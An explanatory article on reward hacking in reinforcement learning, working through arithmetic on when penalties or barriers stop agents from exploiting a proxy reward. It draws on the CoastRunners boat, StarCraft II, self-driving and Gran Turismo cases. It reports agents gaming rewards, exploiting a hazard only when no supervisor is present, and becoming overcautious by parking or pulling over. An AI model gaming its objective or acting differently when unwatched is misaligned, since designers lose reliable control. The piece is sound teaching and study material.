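# Whether penalties and barriers can stop reinforcement learning agents from exploiting a reward function

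## Rewards, shortcuts and two ways of blocking them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated road, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A human designer usually writes the rule that computes the reward. Sometimes the agent finds a way of collecting reward that the designer did not foresee and does not want. The usual first response is to punish that behaviour with a large negative reward or block it with a barrier. Whether either response works depends largely on arithmetic, which a toy example can illustrate.

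### A car on a circuit

Suppose a designer wants a simulated car to drive one lap of a small circuit. Ten checkpoints lie along the road, five time steps apart at normal speed, with the last on the finish line. At each time step, the agent observes the car's position and speed, then picks an action such as accelerating, steering or reversing. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. At first the car moves more or less at random. During training, the learning algorithm changes the policy by making an action more likely if more reward than usual followed it.

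The designer gives the car 1 point whenever it drives forwards over a checkpoint, and 10 points for completing the lap. One run of the task is called an episode. The episode ends, which is called termination, when the car completes the lap, hits a wall, or reaches 200 steps. After termination, the car can't gain or lose any more points.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. How much less depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay:

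$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

The choice of $\gamma$ can matter a lot. The 10-point bonus arrives at step 50, so from the starting line it is worth $10 \times 0.99^{49}$, or about 6.1 points, if $\gamma$ is 0.99. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it is worth less than 0.06 points, which gives the agent almost no incentive to head for the finish line. From here on, $\gamma$ is 1 to keep the sums easy, so a clean lap has a return of 20.

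Each checkpoint gives its reward every time the car crosses it, so a car can cross the first one, back up, and cross it again. If that takes four steps, a car that does nothing else crosses 49 times before the episode ends and earns 49 points. It can earn 57 by shuttling back and forth 37 times and then driving the lap just before time runs out. This reward therefore makes a quick lap a poor choice, even though a quick lap is what the designer wanted.

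### Why the reward is a stand-in

Rewarding an agent only for the outcome its designer wants often teaches it nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 firsthand anecdotes from machine learning, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but a beginner wins so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives the learning algorithm nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends.

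The score is a proxy reward, which means that the agent trains on it as a stand-in for what the designer wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that proxy rewards for intermediate targets arrive more often and can speed up learning, but warns that the agent may then keep returning to the intermediate target. Something similar happened in a 2021 NetHack competition, where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

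In other tasks, the difficulty is measuring what the designer wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an imaginary robot that is meant to keep an office clean. Because the robot can detect mess only through its cameras, the designer rewards it for seeing none, and it can earn that reward by closing its eyes. If the designer instead rewards bleach consumption, because good cleaning uses up bleach, the robot pours the bleach down the drain. This second failure is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

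Reward hacking means earning high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the designer's aim, and the specific unintended behaviour is called the shortcut. Amodei and colleagues point out that, for the agent, a loophole is part of how the environment works rather than a malfunction, so using it is as valid a strategy as any other. Careful designers can face this problem too, because a formal theorem shows that almost every proxy can be hacked if every possible policy is allowed.

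### The boat that never finished

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company was using a collection of games to train and measure agents, including a boat race called CoastRunners. A human player understands that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

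The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it did not finish the race. On average, it still scored about 20 percent more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

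That last detail rules out too little training as the explanation. Circling was the better policy under the agent's reward function, so the reward would not have led a more capable learner to race instead.

The boat was already suffering fires and collisions. These look like failures to a viewer, but OpenAI had trained the agent on the score, and the points it earned in the lagoon more than made up for any time lost to mishaps. A designer who watched the video might well deduct points for catching fire, or might close off the lagoon. Clark and Amodei report trying neither. They suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on the agent's episodes, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. Their warning about the last idea is relevant to penalties generally. An agent that had received only small penalties for driving off the road in many racing games might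 wrongly infer that leaving the road matters little in a new setting with higher stakes.

The mechanism is easier to inspect in a much smaller, grid-based boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments. The boat should sail clockwise round a ring of eight tiles, four of which carry arrows. The agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow and loses 1 point for every step. The environment also tracks clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement, a separate measure that the agent never sees.

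A boat sailing properly lands on an arrow tile every second step, so its rewards run +2, −1, +2, −1. A boat that repeatedly steps onto one arrow tile and back off gets the same rewards. Each collects 50 points over a 100-step episode, and no discount factor can separate them because their rewards match at every step. The hidden measure does separate them, because the second boat makes no progress. Although the shortcut only ties with the intended behaviour, an agent trained on the proxy alone still discovers it by itself. For this reason, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which needed well-behaved boats for its experiments, trained them on the hidden measure.

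### A price or a wall

Penalties and barriers are the two quick fixes for a shortcut. A penalty is a negative reward that the agent receives when the environment detects a listed event, such as a collision. It makes the shortcut less rewarding but leaves it available. A barrier is meant to make the shortcut impossible by changing the environment or the actions the agent may take.

Dharna and colleagues divide their anecdotes in a similar way. They say that designers generally have to revise the reward when it is at fault, and usually have to fix bugs or add constraints when the environment permits too much. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy, and one of their cases could have been fixed either way. Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The agents learned to run out of the zone in which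 they had control, and the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting. The researchers put up a barrier by changing the zone's boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in. They could instead have penalized the agents for every handover, and Dharna and colleagues say they would then have classified the case under faulty rewards. Designers also combine the two fixes. When agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek won by running away forever across an endless plain, the researchers walled in the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it.

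A penalty is a narrower fix than a better reward, because it adds a term to the proxy but leaves in place the term that rewards the shortcut. It also covers only the events that the designer thought to list. Amodei and colleagues observe that a designer can give a robot negative reward for knocking over a particular vase, but that a room may contain too many "vases" to identify and penalise them all. A penalty also works only when the event is detected. One of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* tasks has a tile on a short route to the goal. Stepping on it loses the agent 30 points, but only in the half of episodes when a supervisor is present, and the agent can tell which episodes those are. The policy with the highest return takes the long way round under supervision and crosses the tile otherwise.

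With either fix, the designer needs to know which behaviour has the highest return among all those still possible. Designers tend to check only whether the shortcut is now worse than the intended behaviour. That comparison is incomplete at best, because some other behaviour may have a higher return than both.

Deducting 0.7 points for each reversal does not stop the car from exploiting the reward. A car that shuttles for the whole episode now earns 49 points and loses 33.6, for a total of 15.4, which is less than the 20 points for a clean lap. But the designer compared only these two policies and overlooked a third that combines them. Each reversal still leads to a checkpoint worth 1 point, a net gain of 0.3, so a car that shuttles 37 times before driving its lap ends up with 31.1 points.

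So the designer tries a barrier instead and removes reverse gear, which makes shuttling impossible. But suppose one bend is wide enough for the car to drive forwards in a full circle and cross the same checkpoint every twelve steps. Twelve circles and a lap earn 32 points. This option existed from the start, but nobody would have seen it in training while reversing scored higher. A larger penalty on reversing, whatever its size, would also have led the car to circle.

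The rivals to the intended behaviour fall into a few types, and each can defeat a fix that looks sound on paper:

- The agent can pay the penalty and carry on, as the shuttling car does, and as racing cars do when they grind along a wall instead of braking for the corner.
- It can refuse the task: if a crash costs 100 points and the car still crashes on half its attempts, a parked car with a return of zero does better than one that tries.
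- It can end the episode early: if the designer charges 1 point per step to discourage dawdling, a clean lap comes to −30, and driving into the nearest wall on the third step comes to −3.
- It can find a new shortcut, which neither the penalty nor the barrier covers.

The StarCraft agents are a partial example of the last type. In one anecdote, agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The agents learned to leave units with regenerating shields alive, wait for the shields to recover and hit them again. Dharna and colleagues say the flight out of bounds happened after the researchers had patched this. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the out-of-bounds anecdote, places it in the first experiments, which ran without the extra reward for damage. The two anecdotes do show two shortcuts in one environment, but they are weaker evidence that closing the first one produced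 the second.

A fix can still work. In the grid boat race, suppose the designer penalises the boat for backing off an arrow tile. Without the penalty, sailing the proper course and moving back and forth both scored 50 points, so a penalty of any size makes the proper course score higher. The boat has no better alternative, because sitting still loses 100 points over the episode, the boat can't end the episode early, and the ring has no room for another loop. A one-way gate behind each arrow would work equally well. The designer can get these fixes right because the environment is small enough to check every alternative, which was hardly true of CoastRunners.

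## Working out how large a penalty has to be

In the grid boat race, a penalty of any size was enough because the shortcut only tied with the proper course. Usually the shortcut earns more than the intended behaviour, and the agent sometimes triggers the penalty by accident while behaving as intended. The penalty can then be too small to stop the shortcut from earning the most, or so large that the agent does better by not trying. The designer can find both limits by comparing the returns from the shortcut, the intended behaviour and not trying.

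### Two limits on the penalty

Before any penalty, let the shortcut earn S on average, an honest attempt at the task earn H, and refusing the task, for example by standing still, earn R. The shortcut triggers a penalty of size P with probability d, and an honest attempt triggers it by accident with probability h. If the penalty applies at most once per episode and refusal never triggers it, the average returns are:

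$$\text{shortcut: } S - dP \qquad \text{honest attempt: } H - hP \qquad \text{refusal: } R$$

The honest attempt beats the shortcut when $H - hP > S - dP$. Collecting the terms in P gives $P(d - h) > S - H$, so if d is greater than h:

$$P > \frac{S - H}{d - h}$$

The penalty has to exceed the shortcut's extra reward divided by d − h, where d is the fraction of shortcut attempts that trigger the penalty and h is the fraction of honest attempts that do. If the shortcut earns 6 points more and triggers the penalty in 70 percent of episodes, against 10 percent for honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 6/0.6, or 10 points. If d is no greater than h, raising the penalty is useless, because every extra point lowers the average score of honest attempts at least as much as that of the shortcut.

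The honest attempt also has to beat refusal, which it does when $H - hP > R$, or:

$$P < \frac{H - R}{h}$$

The upper limit on the penalty is what an honest attempt gains over doing nothing, before any penalty, divided by the chance that the attempt incurs the penalty by accident. If the gain is 5 points and one honest attempt in ten ends in such an accident, a penalty above 50 points makes doing nothing the better policy.

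A workable penalty exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one. Provided that S is larger than H and H is larger than R, the comparison simplifies to:

$$\frac{h}{d} < \frac{H - R}{S - R}$$

P no longer appears, so a designer can check whether any penalty size will work before choosing one. For example, if the shortcut gains twice as much over refusal as an honest attempt does, a penalty can work only if honest attempts trigger it less than half as often as the shortcut does.

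### An invented bridge

In an invented example, an agent stands at the near end of a bridge that takes five steps to cross. Reaching the far side earns 10 points, and leaving at the near end earns 1. Because of a badly placed bonus, deliberately leaping off the bridge earns 14. The designer then subtracts P points for every fall, so a leap now earns 14 − P. An accidental fall misses the bonus, so its reward is −P. There is no discounting, and the sensor detects every fall, so d is 1.

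Suppose first that the agent has a 1 percent chance of slipping off at each step. It gets across with probability $0.99^5$, or about 95.1 percent, so H is about 9.51 and h is about 0.049. The penalty has to be between (14 − 9.51)/(1 − 0.049), or about 4.7, and (9.51 − 1)/0.049, or about 174. A designer who guessed 10, 50 or 100 would succeed.

With a 20 percent chance of slipping, the agent crosses only 32.8 percent of the time. H drops to 3.28 and h rises to 0.672, so the penalty would have to be both above 32.7 and below 3.4, which is impossible.

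| Chance of slipping at each step | Chance of crossing | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.0 | no limit |
| 1% | 95.1% | 4.7 | 174 |
| 5% | 77.4% | 8.1 | 29.8 |
| 9% | 62.4% | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 32.7 | 3.4 |

The two limits meet when the slip rate is just under 9.5 percent. At higher slip rates, the agent leaps while P is below 13, because leaping then earns 14 − P, which is more than the 1 point for leaving. Once P is above 13, it leaves. A designer who saw the agent leaping at a penalty of 10 would probably try 20, which would stop the leaping but still wouldn't get the agent to cross.

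Raising the penalty fails here because it also lowers the return from honest attempts to cross. With a 20 percent chance of slipping, each extra point of penalty lowers the average return from crossing by 0.67 points. Removing the bonus works better. With no bonus and no penalty, even an agent that slips this often earns 3.28 points by crossing and 1 by leaving, so it crosses.

### How control over the outcome changes the limits

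The lower limit in the table rises along with the slip rate, from 4 to 32.7. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a general version of this effect. They consider environments in which every episode ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state, such as lava, and look for a penalty that makes the best policy as safe as the environment allows. Their penalty has the size

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min}) \times \frac{D}{C}$$

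unless a single ordinary step can already cost more. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, and D is the longest time that an episode can be expected to last. C, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when the agent's actions settle the outcome and falls towards 0 as chance takes over.

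The formula has the same form as the lower limit. The reward range multiplied by D is a worst-case estimate of S − H, and C replaces d − h. In the smallest example in *ROSARL*, a chain of four states with a randomness setting p below one half, C and d − h both equal 1 − 2p. Because it uses a worst-case estimate, the formula can give a larger penalty than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any penalty below the formula's value produces unsafe policies, but they also report that a smaller one was sometimes enough in the chain.

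They then tested the idea on a grid where the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 0.1 points per step and had to avoid a lava tile. The agent estimated the penalty as it trained, using the gap between the highest and lowest returns it had predicted so far. When its moves never slipped, it settled on a fairly small penalty and rarely fell in. At slip rates of 25 and 50 percent, it settled on larger penalties, which led it to take longer, safer routes. It still fell in more often, because it started right next to the lava and a larger penalty couldn't stop it from slipping.

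Neither *ROSARL* nor *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper limit on the penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is always enough in a broad class of control problems, as long as a system that can no longer be saved fails within a bounded time. They also prove that larger penalties leave the best policy unchanged. However, both papers make assumptions that remove the upper limit. *Safe Value Functions* studies systems without randomness that start in states from which failure is avoidable, so h is 0. *ROSARL* allows accidents but assumes that an agent which never finishes loses reward without end, so refusal is infinitely bad. Neither set of assumptions holds for a robot that can slip and can also stand still without losing reward.

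### Missed offences and false alarms

Suppose the sensor, which has so far detected every fall, now misses half of them, whether the agent leapt or slipped. This halves both d and h, so both limits on the penalty double. With a 1 percent chance of slipping, the workable penalties then run from about 9.4 to 347. The designer can compensate for the missed falls by doubling the penalty.

A sensor that mainly misses the shortcut causes more trouble, because d falls and h doesn't. If it registers every accidental fall but only one leap in ten, the penalty has to be between 88 and 174. If it registers fewer than about 7.5 percent of leaps, no penalty works. This kind of failure is quite likely in practice, because an agent can usually carry out a shortcut in several ways, and training favours whichever sets off the sensor least.

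False alarms lower the upper limit instead. If the sensor detects every real fall but also reports one on 5 percent of safe crossings, the largest workable penalty drops from 174 to 88, while the smallest barely changes. A designer who makes a detector more sensitive should therefore check how often it goes off during good behaviour. Economists analyse legal fines in a similar way. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys a theory whose basic elements include the probability and size of a sanction, and whose extensions include mistakes.

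An average value for d is also misleading if the agent can tell when the sensor is on. In the gridworld with a part-time supervisor, d averages one half, but if the agent can see the supervisor, d is 1 in some episodes and 0 in the others. No penalty, however large, has any effect in the episodes where d is 0. The limits therefore have to hold separately in every situation that the agent can distinguish.

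### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting weakens a late penalty in the same way that poor detection weakens an uncertain one. If the penalty follows the shortcut by k steps, its weight shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^k$. Let j be the corresponding delay after an honest accident, and let S, H and R now be discounted returns. The two limits become:

$$\frac{S - H}{\gamma^k d - \gamma^j h} < P < \frac{H - R}{\gamma^j h}$$

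The left-hand limit holds only if $\gamma^k d$ is larger than $\gamma^j h$. If both delays are the same, the designer can compensate by multiplying the penalty by $1/\gamma^k$. For a delay of 50 steps, this factor is about 1.7 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 194 when it is 0.9. If only the shortcut's penalty is delayed, the lower limit rises and the upper one doesn't change, so there may be no penalty that satisfies both limits when the agent is short-sighted.

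Crashes are often late in this sense. A car that is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action will now prevent the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out a sufficient penalty for such cases. They assume that a doomed agent fails within $H^*$ steps, and that after failing it pays C points at every step forever. (Here C is a penalty, not controllability.) At best, a doomed agent earns the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, until it fails. At worst, a safe agent earns the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, at every step. Safety wins even in this comparison if:

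$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a failure ten steps away, C has to exceed about 0.11 if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 1.9 if it is 0.9. For a failure 50 steps away, the thresholds are about 0.65 and 193. Massiani and colleagues also find that the required penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps before the failure, and warn that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large one. Raising $\gamma$ or detecting the dangerous behaviour earlier can be more practical than raising the penalty. For example, a car can be penalised for speeding while it is still able to stop.

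Like the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, this formula applies to environments without randomness. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments, where the denominator of one fraction becomes $q\gamma^H - p$. Here q is the least chance that a too-risky action leads to failure within H steps, and p is the level of risk at which an action counts as too risky. The expression plays the role of d − h and has to be positive. But Thomas and colleagues also note that q can't exceed p, which makes the expression negative, so the extension doesn't yield a penalty that works. This reflects a real difficulty, because an action just below the threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it, so a penalty for failure can hardly separate them.

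### Why competence decides

The upper limit also shows how accident-prone an agent can be before a given penalty makes it refuse. On the invented bridge, crossing and leaving are equally good when the chance of falling is 9/(10 + P). With a penalty of 100, crossing is worthwhile up to an 8.2 percent chance of a fall. If the designer wants the agent to stay off the bridge unless that chance is below 1 percent, the penalty has to be 890. The agent with a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step will then refuse to cross, as the designer intended.

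Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked, one that completes its trip and one that crashes halfway, and calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Nine papers gave enough detail for the comparison. In seven, the reward function scored the crash above staying parked, so driving scored better at any crash rate. The other two scored staying parked above the crash, but even under the stricter one, driving still scored better at about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

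There may be a practical reason why these penalties look far too small. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a penalty that reflects how bad a crash really is would be far above the upper limit for that agent, and the agent would learn to stay parked. Racing agents have ended up standing still in much the same way. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

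The invented bridge example gives a reason to prefer the first suggestion when there is a tempting shortcut. A penalty of 20 suits an agent that slips 1 percent of the time, which earns about 8.5 points by crossing, 1 by leaving and −6 by leaping. But if the agent slips 20 percent of the time early in training, crossing earns it about −10, so it leaves and stops practising crossing. With a starting penalty of 5, it leaps instead, because leaping earns 9 points and crossing slightly less than 0. Gradually increasing the penalty would then move it from leaping to leaving, unless it learned to slip less often in the meantime. An agent that can already cross fairly reliably doesn't have this problem.

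A classroom exercise from CS188, the introductory artificial intelligence course at the University of California, Berkeley, isolates the upper limit on penalty size. DeNero and Klein's source code for the exercise, *gridworld.py*, defines a map called BridgeGrid, a single row of cells between an exit worth 1 point and an exit worth 10. The agent starts next to the 1-point exit and needs five moves to reach the other. Cells worth −100 line both sides of the row. The default discount factor is 0.9 and the default noise is 0.2, which means that one move in five goes sideways, into one of the −100 cells. Williams College's *Project 3*, which reuses the exercise, states that the best policy under these settings does not cross. It asks students to change either the discount or the noise, but not both, so that the best policy does cross.

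With the default settings, heading for the far exit is worth about −49.9 and heading for the near one about −17.3. Unlike on the invented bridge, refusing to cross is also dangerous, because even the single move to the near exit has a 20 percent chance of ending in the chasm. The agent gains nothing by jumping, so there is no shortcut to deter and the penalty has no lower limit. With the discount and noise unchanged, the agent crosses only when the penalty for falling into the chasm is less than about 3.6 points, a small fraction of the actual 100.

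Those figures describe the best policy, which a learning agent doesn't have at first. On BridgeGrid, an agent that picks its directions at random falls in about 73 percent of episodes and reaches the 10-point exit in about one episode in 780, at any noise level. It therefore incurs the penalty many times before it first receives the reward meant to justify the risk.

### Rivals that nobody listed

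The two limits can be wrong if the list of behaviours behind them is incomplete. S has to be the return of the best shortcut still available, and the designer may not know what that is. Suppose the sensor on the invented bridge covers only the first three steps. With a 1 percent slip, an agent can walk three steps and then leap unseen, which earns about 13.6 points before any penalty, while crossing earns 9.5. Both risk the penalty only on the first three steps, in about 3 percent of attempts. Raising the penalty therefore lowers both returns equally, and the unseen leap stays about 4 points ahead whatever the penalty's size. The toy car's designer also overlooked a competing behaviour. Refusal can hide competing behaviours too, because an agent may be able to escape later penalties by ending the episode early.

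A designer can at least measure the behaviours on the list. Training an agent without the penalty gives an estimate of S, and running the detector on replays of the shortcut gives d. Running a policy that does nothing gives R. Estimating H and h takes an agent that attempts the task honestly, perhaps one trained to copy human demonstrations, and the designer needs to measure both again as the agent improves. A penalty size taken from another project can't replace these measurements. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-specific coefficients, which can make an agent overly cautious.

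The calculation also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest return. If it doesn't, a penalty of 3 on the invented bridge may appear to work only because the agent has never tried leaping, and it may find the shortcut in a longer training run. A penalty of 100 is well within the limits for an agent with a 1 percent chance of slipping, but it can fail if the agent gives up after its first few falls, before it becomes that steady.

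## Choosing the form of a collision penalty

The penalties described so far are fixed numbers, applied in full whenever the sensor goes off. A designer can also make the penalty for a collision increase with speed, or apply it only when the agent is to blame. Researchers at Sony and their academic partners tried all three forms while training agents to drive in Gran Turismo, a series of realistic racing games for the PlayStation.

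### Using the wall as a brake

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for time trials, in which a driver races against the clock rather than other cars. The reward at each step, a proxy for lap time, was the distance the agent had just advanced along the centre line of the track.

The agent acted ten times per second in training, and its discount factor was 0.982 for the faster of the two cars. A metre gained five seconds from now therefore counts for 0.40 of a metre gained immediately, and a metre gained ten seconds from now for 0.16. Braking loses distance at once and regains it later, on the way out of the corner and along the next straight, so discounting made braking look worse than it was. With no penalty for touching walls, the agents didn't brake for sharp curves and ground along the wall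 until the track straightened.

A fixed penalty for wall contact didn't solve this. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, so as not to risk touching a wall at all. What worked was a penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed. While the car was touching a wall, its reward at each step was:

$$r_t = \text{progress}_t - c_w \lVert v_t \rVert^2$$

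Here $v_t$ is the car's velocity and $c_w$ is a constant. Fuchs and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the acceleration a car loses when it hits a wall depends on its kinetic energy, which is proportional to squared speed for a car of a given mass.

The paper sets $c_w$ to 0.0005 but doesn't state the units. If distance is in metres and speed in metres per second, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) advances 2 metres in a step and loses 0.2 points for touching the wall. At 50 m/s (180 km/h), it advances 5 metres and loses 1.25 points. If speed is in kilometres per hour, the penalties are about 2.6 and 16.2 points, which is more than the car earns from its progress. So we can't tell from the published constant whether a step against the wall was worse than standing still or only less rewarding than a clean step. With either unit, going 2.5 times as fast makes the penalty 6.25 times as large.

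With this penalty, the agents beat the best lap of every human player in the comparison data, which came from past online competitions:

| Car and track | Agent | Fastest human | Median human | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi TT Cup, first track | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 1:22.300 | 52,303 |
| Mazda Demio, first track | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 1:47.259 | 28,083 |
| Audi TT Cup, harder track | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 2:13.980 | 52,335 |

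A game update later changed how the Audi handled. In a new comparison with 71,005 players, the agent's time was 1:14.686 and the fastest human's was 1:14.775. The agents had also learned to brake, and on the harder track the car began slowing about 100 metres before the hairpin.

These lap times show that an agent can drive extremely fast with a squared-speed penalty. We can't tell how much the penalty contributed, because Fuchs and colleagues describe their trials with fixed penalties in a single sentence, without giving the sizes they tried or the resulting lap times. A fixed penalty between the sizes the agent ignored and those that made it stand still might have worked.

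The learned braking was also specific to its training conditions. When the researchers moved one agent to a different track without retraining it, it got stuck in the hairpin. On the original track with less grip, it ran into the outer edge in the three sharpest curves. A penalty acts only during training, so it can't correct how a policy later handles a corner that wasn't part of that training.

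### Why scaling with speed helps

A fixed penalty can fail no matter what size it is. Suppose two cars take the same corner. One grinds along 40 metres of wall at 40 m/s. The other brakes for the corner, slightly misjudges it and brushes 10 metres of wall at 10 m/s. Each car touches the wall for one second, or ten steps. Over the eight seconds around the corner, the grinding car advances 200 metres and the braking car 195.

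A fixed penalty of P points per step takes 10P points from each car. The grinding car therefore stays 5 points ahead whatever P is, and once P is above 20, a parked car scores higher than either. A designer who raised the penalty gradually would see the car first grind along the wall and then stop driving. Fuchs and colleagues report the same pattern.

If the penalty is c times the squared speed, it comes to 16,000c for grinding and 1,000c for brushing the wall. The braking car now scores higher than the grinding car once c exceeds about 0.00033, and higher than the parked car until c reaches 0.195, nearly 600 times as large. The published constant of 0.0005 falls inside this range whether speed is in metres per second or kilometres per hour. A range this wide gives a designer a good chance of finding a value that works.

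The example is unfavorable to fixed penalties because both cars touch the wall for equally long. If the braking car touched it for less time, some fixed penalties would work. But an agent that is just learning to brake will often hit the wall anyway, and a penalty that ignores speed then gives it little reward for braking. Hitting the wall at 40 m/s instead of 50 leaves a fixed penalty unchanged if the contact lasts equally long, but reduces a squared penalty by 36 percent at each step. With a squared penalty, the learning algorithm can therefore improve the policy gradually, by making the car brake a little earlier each time, even before the car has taken a corner without hitting the wall.

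If a fixed penalty applies at every step of contact, it even favours scraping the wall at high speed, because a fast car gets past the wall sooner. The table compares the total cost of scraping along 50 metres of wall under three forms of penalty, where v is the speed in metres per second and k is another constant:

| Penalty per step | Total at 20 m/s | Total at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: P | 25P | 10P |
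| Proportional to speed: kv | 500k | 500k |
| Proportional to squared speed: cv² | 10,000c | 25,000c |

With a penalty proportional to speed, a car receives the same total penalty for each metre it scrapes along a wall, however fast it is going. Only the penalty proportional to speed squared gives a faster car a larger penalty per metre.

The weakness of scaling the penalty with speed is that it barely penalizes slow contact. That is acceptable in a time trial, where a gentle touch does little harm and already loses the agent time. It would be much less suitable for a robot that carries glassware, whose designer would probably want a fixed penalty for any contact as well as one that rises with speed.

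### Wall and off-course penalties in later agents

Sony's next agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), kept the squared form. Its wall penalty is proportional to the square of the car's speed in kilometres per hour, multiplied by the time the car spent touching the wall since the last step (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*). On two of the three tracks, the agent received a similar penalty for time spent off the course, which in this game means having at least three tyres out of bounds.

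The off-course penalty targets a different shortcut, cutting corners. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, an agent without this penalty drove faster by ignoring the track limits. According to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), the game would have added 28 seconds in penalties. On another track, Lago Maggiore, the penalty improved both speed and compliance. When Wurman and colleagues removed it, the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the course limits fell from 98 to 90 percent.

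Squaring the speed could make the penalties very large at racing speeds, which destabilised the network that predicts future reward. Wurman and colleagues therefore limited the size of that network's updates. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars can exceed 300 km/h and corners are particularly easy to cut, they also made the off-course penalty proportional to speed instead of squared speed. They then doubled it in the first and last chicanes, the tight S-shaped bends where corner-cutting was the greatest problem.

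Two later agents, which drive from camera images, use the simpler form throughout. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, penalize speed multiplied by time in contact with a wall, and speed multiplied by time off the course, each with a weight of 10. The wall penalty is meant to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly, the shortcut the 2021 agents found. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, kept the off-course weight at 10 and raised the wall weight to 20.

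Speed multiplied by time is distance, so these weights set a penalty per metre of wall contact. If both papers measure in metres and seconds, each agent earns 1 point per metre of progress, while the 2024 agent loses 10 points per metre along the wall and the 2025 agent loses 20. Grinding along a wall would then lose points at any speed, unless it saved many metres elsewhere. An agent that spent more than a tenth of its distance against the wall, or a twentieth with the higher weight, would score better by staying parked. An untrained agent may well touch the wall that much, but it has to improve only moderately before driving scores better than parking.

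Squaring the speed isn't essential, since the agent of Vasco and colleagues drove excellently with the linear penalty. In each of three combinations of car and track, it set a faster lap than any of more than 130,000 human players. It beat the fastest human in 94.0 percent of its test laps at Monza, 99.8 percent in Tokyo and all of them at Spa. Squaring may still work better for a less capable learner. The results don't show whether it does, because Vasco and colleagues tested changes to the agent's inputs and training method, not to the penalty.

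### Other cars and the problem of blame

A wall doesn't move, so any contact with it results from the agent's own driving, but in a race an opponent can cause the collision. An opponent who brakes a fraction of a second early may leave the car behind no time to react. But a driver who always gives way to be safe will never win. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On From Nature Cover to Open Frontier* calls sportsmanship the hardest problem of the project.

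In competitive races, human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty. Their rules are ambiguous. They tolerate small accidental bumps and consider the consequences of a collision. The game signaled to GT Sophy when it had touched another car, but not who was at fault.

Sony AI's researchers first penalized their agent for every collision, regardless of blame. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that this made the agent too cautious. It sometimes braked near opponents or gave way when they approached, because it was penalized for their mistakes as well as its own. To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

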